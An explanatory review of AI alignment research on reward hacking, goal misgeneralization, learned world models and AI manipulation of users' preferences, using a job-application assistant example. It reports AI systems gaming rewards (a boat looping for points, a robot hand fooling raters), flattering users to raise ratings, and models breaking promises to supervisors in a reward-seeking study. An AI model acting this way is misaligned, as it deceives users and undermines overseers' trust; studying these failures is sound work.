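# Unintended goals in AI agents with learned world models, and the manipulation of human preferences

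## Rewards, goals, world models and manipulation explained

Designers of AI systems seldom write out the behavior they want step by step. Instead, they train the system by scoring what it does and using an algorithm to strengthen whatever scored well. A system trained this way can end up pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. If it has also learned to predict how people respond, it may reach a high score by changing the people who give the scores. Unintended goals are a subject of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The question of which ways of changing a person are wrong is older, and philosophers discuss it under the name of manipulation.

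Suppose an assistant helps a man write job applications. He rates each session from one to ten, and the company trains the assistant to get high ratings. The assistant can get them by helping him write better letters or by making him easier to please. Weeks of praise may lead him to crave praise and dislike criticism, so that he gives a nine for a mediocre letter that comes with a compliment. The company sees much the same ratings in either case.

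### How training works

*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) defines an agent as a system that chooses actions to accomplish a task. In reinforcement learning, the agent improves by trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot receives a reward, which is a positive number for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and a negative number for breaking it. The robot's policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to reward become more likely.

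Training normally maximizes the sum of rewards over time, so an action can increase the total through its later effects. Suppose honest help earns the job-application assistant a 7 in every session, while flattery earns only a 6 at first, because the man finds it a little embarrassing, but raises every later rating to 9. Over ten sessions, honest help earns 10 × 7 = 70 points and flattery earns 6 + 9 × 9 = 87. Training would favor flattery if it credited the first action with the whole sum, but honest help if it counted only the rating right after that action. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos a person sees. A recommender cannot get anyone addicted in one step, but a capable one that optimizes over many steps could try.

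An agent has to predict later effects to exploit them deliberately. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes and how the change depends on the agent's actions. In some agents, the world model is a separate component. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how the agent PlaNet uses its world model. PlaNet generates many possible action sequences, predicts the course of events each would produce, estimates the total reward of each course with a second learned model, and refines its plan accordingly. Other agents consist of a single network with no such visible parts, and it is much harder to establish whether they predict and plan internally.

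People are part of an agent's environment. Ngo and colleagues write that it would help a policy score well to know how humans will respond to its behavior, and in particular what its supervisors are looking for and what would make them unhappy. Better prediction reduces blunders, but it makes an agent safer only if the agent is planning toward the right outcome. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the part that estimates reward is systematically off, a better model of the world can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong outcome.

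Training also covers only some of the situations an agent will later meet. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the situations in training and those the agent meets later. For example, the job-application assistant might be trained on professional editors' ratings and then be used by teenagers. Two policies can score equally well in training and start to behave differently only after such a shift. Which one training produces depends on the network's built-in tendencies and partly on chance, such as the random initial values of its parameters (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*).

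### Three routes to an unintended goal

The simplest explanation is that the reward was wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2016 in which researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. They assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats and repeatedly caught fire, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

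The problem remains when a person does the scoring. In another experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched a simulated robot hand and judged its attempts to grasp an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains the general difficulty. Developers cannot train on what they actually want, so they train on a proxy built from human ratings, AI labels or automatic checks. The reward is wrong whenever the proxy ranks outputs differently from the true objective.

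A correct reward does not guarantee the intended goal either. The agent may learn a proxy goal, one that coincides with the intended goal throughout training and parts from it later. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and one of their examples needs no game or robot. They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating sums such as *j* + *o* − 6. In each dialogue the computer asked the user for the missing values and then gave the answer, and each sum had exactly two unknowns. Then they gave Gopher the sum 6 + 2. It asked what 6 was, waited for the reply, and answered 8. Nothing in the ten dialogues was mistaken. They fitted "ask for what is missing", and they fitted "ask at least once before answering" equally well. (Gopher learned here from examples instead of rewards; Shah and colleagues define the failure for any kind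 of learning.)

In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new situation still has the skills for the intended task but competently uses them to do something else. Gopher, for example, could still do the arithmetic, and the agent in the game CoinRun could still run to the end of the level, but it ignored the coin. An agent that acts incompetently in a new situation has lost a capability, which is a different and often milder failure.

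Some goals begin as means to other goals. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Training had more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. Testing had more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys after they had stopped being useful. Surplus keys are harmless, but subgoals that help with nearly everything are more worrying. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists knowledge, power and resources among them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that training will reinforce habits such as acquiring resources, seeking influence and hiding bad behavior from overseers. It treats flattery by models trained on human feedback as an early example of influence-seeking. For the job-application assistant, the obvious subgoal would be gaining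 the man's trust, because he would then be more likely to accept its later suggestions.

These routes overlap, and authors draw the lines differently. AI 2027 treats the all-purpose subgoals as a special kind of proxy goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recognizes only two sources, a flawed specification and goal misgeneralization, and gives a hypothetical example that involves both. Developers reward a coding assistant for the number of its code changes that go into use, and it learns the goal of getting changes into use instead of writing good code. The reward is flawed because changes with subtle faults also go into use. But both goals fit the training record, so the flaw alone does not determine which one the assistant learns.

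These problems are worth distinguishing mainly because their remedies differ. The remedy for a wrong reward is a better reward. More varied training may correct a proxy goal, because it produces situations where the proxy and the intended goal conflict. A subgoal that helps in almost every training situation is probably the hardest to train away, because it rarely conflicts with the intended goal.

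### Incentive, behavior and learned goal

The sum of 87 against 70 shows only that the job-application assistant has an incentive to flatter. Carroll and colleagues say that an incentive for a behavior exists if the behavior would increase the reward the system receives in training, and they stress that a system need not act on it. The system may not learn the behavior if it has too little data, too little training or too small a network, or if training settles on another strategy that works well enough.

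Analysis is enough to show that an agent has an incentive. The usual tool is a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the agent's decisions, the relevant facts about the world, and the reward. If a path leads from a decision through the user's preferences to the reward, the agent has an incentive to control those preferences. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives exact graphical tests for diagrams with a single decision. However, the result depends on the diagram being accurate, and Carroll and colleagues concede that it is often unclear which variables and arrows a real training setup calls for. For example, a person's beliefs, tastes and moods do not divide neatly into separate variables.

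Evidence of a behavior has to come from observing the system, preferably with a comparison. For example, researchers can test whether the assistant flatters more after training on ratings than it did before, or whether it flatters more when the user responds to flattery. A single bad transcript is weak evidence of a pattern, since even an untrained network has a tiny chance of producing manipulative output.

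Saying that a system has learned a goal is a stronger claim still, because it means the system steers toward some outcome across varied situations. Shah and colleagues require only that the behavior can be viewed as performing a task well, not that the system represents the goal internally or has a "desire" to pursue it. Ngo and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the policy consistently selects its behavior by predicting whether it will lead to a favored set of outcomes. Under either definition, good behavior in training is weak evidence of which goal the system learned, because too many goals would produce it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes three kinds of motivation that could all earn top scores: seeking reward or something very close to it, seeking influence as a means to some other end, and a mix of narrower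 drives that together happen to score well.

Researchers can separate them by finding or creating a situation where they lead to different actions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this for reward-seeking, which means acting in order to score well, rather than merely having been shaped by scores. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and trained copies on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other described one that rewards honesty. They then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The version from late in the run broke the promise 87 percent of the time after training on the task-completion documents and 9 percent after training on the honesty documents. For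 a version from early in the run, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader drove the late model's choice, at least in that setting, but it doesn't show why. A model that values approval for its own sake and a model that seeks approval to protect some other aim would both count as reward-seekers on this test, and Højmark and colleagues say that their definition does not distinguish them.

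### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

A preference shift is any change over time, good or bad, in what a person wants or approves of. People's preferences also change without AI, often for the better. Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation, as a precaution. Carroll and colleagues object that this would count as manipulation a program that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn more, although changing the students is its whole purpose and a student might well ask for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a similar change in beliefs as arguably beneficial. In the experiment it cites, conversations with GPT-4 lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points among 2,190 participants, and the effect was still present two months later.

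On the most common account, acceptable influence differs from manipulation in how it affects a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as offering relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, with open aims, so that it succeeds only if the case survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The assistant persuades the man if it tells him that his second paragraph ignores what the employer asked for. It deceives him if it says recruiters loved his letter when none has read it. If it praises him until he stops wanting criticism, it manipulates him, possibly without saying anything false. Carroll and colleagues give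 another example of manipulation by truth, in which someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane mentions some recent crashes.

What counts as manipulation is disputed. Carroll and colleagues think it probably has to be covert, because a person who sees the influence is persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that a guilt trip can work on people who know what is happening to them. This seems to be a real counterexample, so covertness is better treated as a warning sign than as part of the definition. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is also difficult, because graphic pictures of smokers' lungs add no new information and work on the emotions, yet few people would call them clearly manipulative.

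Harm is no easier to define. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They think manipulation always involves the first, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation. The second occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. Judging the outcome requires a baseline. It is more sensible to compare the man with who he would have become without the assistant than with his former self, because the latter comparison would count everything he has learned as damage. But someone has to decide whether he would instead have had another assistant, a human editor or no help at all, and formal models of changing preferences have the same problem.

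Preference manipulation changes what a person wants by bypassing their reasoning, and the change serves the system's objective. To show that a real system does this, an investigator has to answer four questions.

- **What did the designers reward?** In the assistant's case, the man's ratings, which measure his satisfaction and only indirectly the quality of his letters.
- **What did the system model?** It may have learned only which letters people like, or also how praise today alters what this man will like next month.
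- **What did it pursue?** Better letters, high ratings and the man's trust would look alike for a long time.
- **How could anyone tell?** More ratings would not help. An investigator could pair the assistant with users who mark flattery down, or change what it believes the company rewards, and could check whether its regular users come to accept worse letters than similar people who never used it.

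## Evidence that capable agents learn models of their world

Researchers have long disagreed about whether model-free agents, built without a separate world model, can become broadly capable without learning one anyway. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that they could, on the grounds that the world is its own best model and an agent can act well by sensing and responding to it.

Recent work suggests that capable agents learn models of their world, at least in simple environments. Several theorems show that if an agent does well at a large enough set of long and varied goals, its choices must carry information about how the environment works. Researchers have also looked inside a network that plays a puzzle game and found plans that it uses to choose its moves.

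### A theorem about agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) provides the central result. It describes an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition probability P for each combination of state, action and next state. It defines a world model as a table of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

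The theorem assumes a simple environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

The agent must also be able to take on many different goals. The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step, or eventually. These combine into sequences, and a goal may allow a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

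The agent doesn't have to be perfect. A failure rate of d means that, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time, an agent with d = 0.1 succeeds at least 72 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can estimate every transition probability from its choices, with an error of at most

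√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

Some worked values show how the bound behaves.

| True probability P | Failure rate d | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |

Making the goals ten times deeper cuts the possible error to roughly a third. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must carry fairly accurate information if its goals are deep enough. Rare events are the exception. In the last row, the possible error is twice the event's probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard.

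### How choices reveal probabilities

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticking door that opens on 70 percent of pushes, and the observer wants to learn this number from the robot's choices alone. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives, both of which require raising an arm and then pushing the door ten times. If the robot raises its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it raises its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. Raising an arm commits the robot to one alternative without affecting the door, so the robot does best by picking the more likely one.

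When k is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a probability of 0.65. When k is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a probability of 0.62. A perfect robot therefore switches arms when k reaches 7, and the observer estimates the door's probability as 7 out of 10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the worse bet would succeed less than 90% as often as the better one. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate would be less precise.

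More attempts give a finer estimate. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the choice of arm adds one, so a depth of 51 corresponds to 25 attempts. The observer fills in the whole table by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

The theorem shows that the robot's choices contain the information, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the robot uses a world model to plan. A huge lookup table listing the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem, although it would never predict anything.

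The experiment by Richens and colleagues has a similar limit. It tests the extraction method but doesn't show that a model-free network learns a world model, because the agents were built to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. Richens and colleagues trained these agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, on 500 to 10,000 steps of experience, and tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. At a goal depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions.

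### Goals that end at the next step

Richens and colleagues also consider myopic agents, whose goals must all be achieved by their next action. They prove that an observer can learn nothing about the size of any transition probability from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal.

This is because a myopic agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely. If the robot picks the left door, that door might open 90 percent of the time and the right one 20 percent, or the left 30 percent and the right 20. The doors might even be equally likely to open, since either choice would then be optimal. To prove the general result, Richens and colleagues consider an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices are consistent with any value between 0 and 1.

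Likewise, a job-application assistant scored one session at a time only needs to predict which reply will get the higher rating in that session. But the theorem shows only that a myopic agent doesn't need a world model. A language model may have one anyway, because it learns a lot about people from text before anyone trains it on ratings. This matters when myopic training is used as a safeguard.

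### Narrow agents and hidden states

The theorem requires a great deal of the agent. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the theorem's goals feel "unnatural". With 25 attempts, a single either-or goal covers 2²⁵ (about 33 million) possible sequences of successes and failures, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize one reward.

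Harwood and colleagues calculated how much an observer who initially considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely learns from seeing the best policy for a single reward. With *s* states and *m* actions, the observer learns exactly *s* log₂ *m* bits. This is because almost every environment has exactly one best policy, and each of the *mˢ* possible policies is best in an equal share of environments, so seeing the best one narrows the possibilities by a factor of *mˢ*. With 20 states and 5 actions, the observer learns about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so an agent can be perfect at one task while its behavior reveals very little about its world.

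This seems to limit the theorem to general agents rather than refute it. The goals also don't need to be complicated. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, such as succeeding several times in a row or failing several times in a row. The agent still has to be competent at such goals for every part of the environment the observer wants to learn about.

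Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to environments the agent sees only in part. But the goals in the proof refer to the true states, which the agent may be unable to see, so it could achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, and all states looked alike, an optimal agent would not need to know anything about the transitions between them.

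Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, starts from observations rather than states. When states are hidden, different underlying mechanisms can produce the same behavior, so good performance no longer reveals the true transition probabilities. Nayebi proves a weaker result: if an agent does well on average at betting on future observations, its memory must distinguish between histories that call for opposite bets, as long as the right bets are clear enough. The bets alone don't reveal exact probabilities, since an agent should bet on an event whether its probability is 60 or 90 percent. An observer can recover the probabilities by asking the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds.

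*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to the way people use language models. It proves that agents which can achieve a range of aims stated in language must have partial world models, which predict well only for the states and actions relevant to those aims. In tests on tabletop robotics tasks, using partial models also led to higher rewards than using full ones. A capable assistant might likewise predict some things about its users very well and others hardly at all.

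### Plans inside a game-playing network

Theorems about behavior can't show how a network arrives at its choices, so researchers have to look inside it. Early evidence came from work by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) on the board game Othello. Richens and colleagues explain that in studies of this kind, researchers learn to read the state of the board from a network's internal activations, then alter those activations to see whether the network responds as if the board had changed. However, a network that represents the current board does not necessarily predict what an action will do.

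In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for predictions in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no separate world model and learned from 250 million steps of play. It processed each position three times before moving.

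Bush and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's activations. For every square, one probe predicted whether the player would step there again and from which direction, and another predicted whether a box would next leave the square and in which direction. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the visible board. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could compute the answer itself, even if the network had not.

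Together, the predictions for all squares form a plan. Bush and colleagues watched these plans develop over successive rounds of processing. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some examples the network began planning an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of processing, the plans predicted the network's later actions more accurately.

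A plan that can be read from a network might still have no effect on its behavior. To test this, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to the same solution, where the network normally took the short one. They then altered the network's activations to mark the short route as one it would never take and the first step of the long route as part of its plan.

Changing the player's planned path made the network solve the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which of its three layers was altered. Random changes of similar size did so in 28 to 34 percent. For changes to a box's planned path, the figures were 56 to 81 percent, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random changes. The decoded plans changed too, which suggests that the network was following a new plan rather than its behavior merely being disrupted.

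The plans also became readable at about the same stage of training as the network began to solve more levels when given extra time. This is strong evidence that the network plans, but weaker evidence of a general world model, because the probes detect what the network predicts will happen under its own future moves, not what would happen under any move. Bush and colleagues also chose in advance which predictions to look for, and Sokoban's grid matches the layout of this network's activations unusually well. They found signs of planning in another type of network and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether agents learn to plan in general.

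### What follows for people

Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose environment includes human minds, because people's beliefs and moods are hidden and the probabilities of their responses change. The proof also needs the same situation to recur many times. An assistant can't praise a man 25 times while he is in the same state of mind, because by the last time he will be used to it. Counting everything that has happened to him as part of the state wouldn't fix this, because no state would ever recur and the agent could no longer reach every state from every other.

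*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) allows for hidden factors. It considers an agent that acts in several environments without being told which one it is in. If two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, and the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory at that point must differ between the two.

Suppose two clients send the assistant identical drafts, but one likes criticism and the other marks it down. The wrong reply loses at least 2 rating points, the assistant falls at most 0.2 points short of the best possible total with either client, and later ratings count almost as much as early ones. Yamin and colleagues' bound then implies that the assistant's memory states for the two clients differ by at least about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Since the drafts are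 the same, the difference must come from earlier conversation. However, the theorem assumes that the hidden factor, here the client's tastes, stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a client whose tastes the assistant is changing.

What an agent learns also depends on which predictions its training rewards. Nayebi stresses that, to perform well, an agent needs to make only the distinctions that its goals test. By this reasoning, ratings collected over many sessions would push the assistant to learn what raises a man's ratings, but not whether his letters got him interviews. Testing whether language models actually form such models of individual users would require probing the language models' internals.

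An agent's goals are separate from its model of people, however accurate that model is. An assistant could use the same predictions to flatter a man or to avoid making him dependent on flattery. In the Sokoban experiment, the altered network took a different route but still pushed the boxes onto the targets. Richens and colleagues describe how goals, models and behavior are related. A planner works out behavior from a goal and a model, and an observer can infer a goal from behavior and a model. With their theorem, an observer can also infer a model from behavior and a known goal.

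An observer who knows only the assistant's behavior may not be able to tell why it flatters the man. It may be pursuing high ratings and correctly predicting that flattery will raise them, or it may be pursuing better letters and wrongly predicting that praise will help him write them. Richens and colleagues hope that overseers will be able to extract world models from capable agents and use them to make those agents safer. But their method relies on the agent competently pursuing whatever goal the observer gives it. If the agent has learned a different goal, its choices may reflect that goal instead, and the extracted model could be wrong.

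## Game agents that learned the wrong goal

An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using networks trained to play this game. The networks are tiny by current standards, but later researchers have used similar games to study how training history shapes an agent's goals and how training could prevent proxy goals.

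### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of a game. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. It earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which ended the level, and nothing for anything else. The terrain and enemies varied between levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

The trained agent reached the coin reliably. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random accessible place in each level, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

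The reward could not distinguish "reach the coin" from "go right" during training, because both goals led to the same place in every level and earned the same 10 points. More levels of the same kind would not have helped. Which goal the agent learned therefore depended on which was easier for the network. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favor proxies that use simpler features or give more frequent signs of progress. Going right plausibly has both advantages, since the coin takes up only a few pixels and the agent reaches it at most once per level.

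An agent that runs right will still touch many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 percent. Without this comparison, the agent's result might have looked like partial success at the intended task.

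Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference probably reflects the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it. A fairer comparison is with an agent that survives equally well but can't see the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such an agent would miss the coin, and their trained agent missed it less often, so the coin may have had some influence on its path.

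Langosco and colleagues reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in some training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels made the agent go for the coin far more often at test time, and raising that share helped further. Varied terrain had taught the agent to get through unfamiliar levels, but it needed varied coin positions to learn to look for the coin.

The agent could have learned to go right or to go to the end wall. Either goal would explain its behavior, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

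The network had a second output, called a critic, which estimated future reward and helped train the policy. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies from the same reward, so an investigator who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have got it wrong.

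### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train language models in several stages with different objectives, so it matters what happens to an early goal when later training rewards something else. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this with 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. It earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Some agents had one training stage of 3 million steps, and others had a second stage of the same length, usually with a different goal object. Some mazes also contained a distractor worth no points.

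Brown and Young then gave every agent a choice between two objects. They used 24 objects, which made 276 pairs. Some of the objects had colors or shapes that had never belonged to a goal. They tested each agent on each pair in 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had not determined how they should choose between most of these objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with a larger gap between two scores meaning a stronger preference. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

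The agents' preferences depended more on shape than on color. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black had the weakest. Black was also the color of the maze walls. Networks of this type often favor shape, so other networks might generalize differently. In an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line favored color. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time.

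Early goals often survived later training. For example, an agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, but the agent learned a weaker preference for the new feature. When trained on a red cross, an agent that had already been trained on a red object developed a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent with no earlier training did.

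To predict such effects, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers, *w*, to match the four colors and six shapes of the test objects. An object with features *φ* has the value *v* = *φ* · *Sw*, where the matrix *S* describes how strongly each feature affects learning and how much learning about one feature spills over to others. If the object is alone in a maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is

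P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

The method then simulates training on these ten numbers instead of on the network's 4.8 million parameters. It increases P + *τh*(P), where *h*(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) measures how uncertain the outcome is. The constant *τ* allows for imperfect learning. Without it, the value of the goal would grow forever, but with it, learning stops when *v* reaches 1/*τ*. If there is no distractor and learning runs to completion, a stage of training changes the numbers to

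*w*(new) = *w*(old) + (1/*τ* − *v*) *Sᵀφ* / ‖*Sᵀφ*‖²

Here *v* is the goal's value before the stage begins. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, nothing spills over, every number starts at 0, and learning stops at a value of 2. Training then splits the missing value equally between the goal's color and its shape.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
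| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training adds the 1 still needed, split equally between red and the cross shape. The diamond shape stays at 1 because the second stage contains no diamonds and so never penalizes a preference for them. The agent ends up valuing a red diamond at 2.5 and a red cross at 2. If offered both, it would choose the diamond, its old goal, about 62 percent of the time, but it would look well trained in any maze that contained only the cross.

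When fitted to all 298 agents, the full method used 57 adjustable numbers and predicted the preferred object in 87.7 percent of cases. A version based only on the last stage of training was correct in 77.3 percent. When Brown and Young left out the runs in which an agent reached neither object, the figures fell to 79 and 72 percent. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the method also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages fairly well.

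The order of the stages mattered less than the example might suggest, since a version that ignored the order was right 87.1 percent of the time. The experiment covers only one kind of network, one training algorithm and simple mazes, with one training run for each sequence of goals. It is good evidence that later training can leave an earlier goal in place, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in language models.

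### Average reward and worst-case regret

An agent can learn a proxy goal even when its training includes some evidence against it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters. It could also collect shields, which protected it from monsters but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In tests lasting 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and still favored shields over apples. Its training had included some evidence that apples earned reward and shields did not, but a policy that overvalued shields had still done well. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

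*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why agents can learn the wrong goal and proposes a remedy. In the paper's terms, a level is "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy goal there can lose the agent a substantial amount of true reward. Ordinary training maximizes average reward and stops at a policy that is only approximately optimal, so rare distinguishing levels have little effect on the result.

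Suppose a CoinRun agent trains on 1,000 levels, earns 1 point for each coin it collects, and finds the coin away from the right-hand end in 5 levels. An agent that always goes right would average 0.995 points, assuming it never hits a misplaced coin by accident, while an agent that always goes to the coin would average 1. If training can end with any policy that averages within 0.01 points of the best, it may end with the one that always goes right. If 90 percent of levels after training have misplaced coins, that agent would average only 0.1 points.

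Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in general that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the accepted error, some policy that perfectly pursues the proxy goal after training will count as good enough. They show only that average reward does not rule out this policy, not that training will find it.

Their remedy is to minimize the agent's worst-case regret. Regret in a level is the best possible expected reward there minus the agent's own expected reward. During training, an adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to reduce it. In the example, the agent that goes right has a regret of 0 in 995 levels and 1 in the other 5. The adversary would choose only those 5, which raises the agent's average regret from 0.005 to 1.

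An agent that goes to the coin has no regret in any level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training accepts only policies within 0.01 of that minimum, an accepted policy has at most 0.01 regret in any level, and so at most 0.01 on average in any mixture of those levels. The remedy therefore works in theory however the mixture changes after training. The designers don't need to know the proxy goal, but they do need to be able to train the agent on distinguishing levels and reward it correctly there. The simplest version of the proof also assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

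Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in a corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of training in the corner and chest games, or about 1 percent in the dish game. In the corner game, every regret-based method they tried worked at 1 percent.

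The results depended heavily on how well the adversary could find high-regret levels. The best method created more of these levels by making small edits to ones it had already found, and calculated regret exactly by solving each maze. It worked in all three games even when only 1 training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But exact regret is rarely available, because nobody knows the best possible score in a complicated environment. A more practical method estimated the best possible score in a level as the highest score the agent had ever achieved there. In the chest game, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it relied on this estimate. This was probably because the agent seldom achieved a high score in the distinguishing levels by chance, which made their estimated regret too small.

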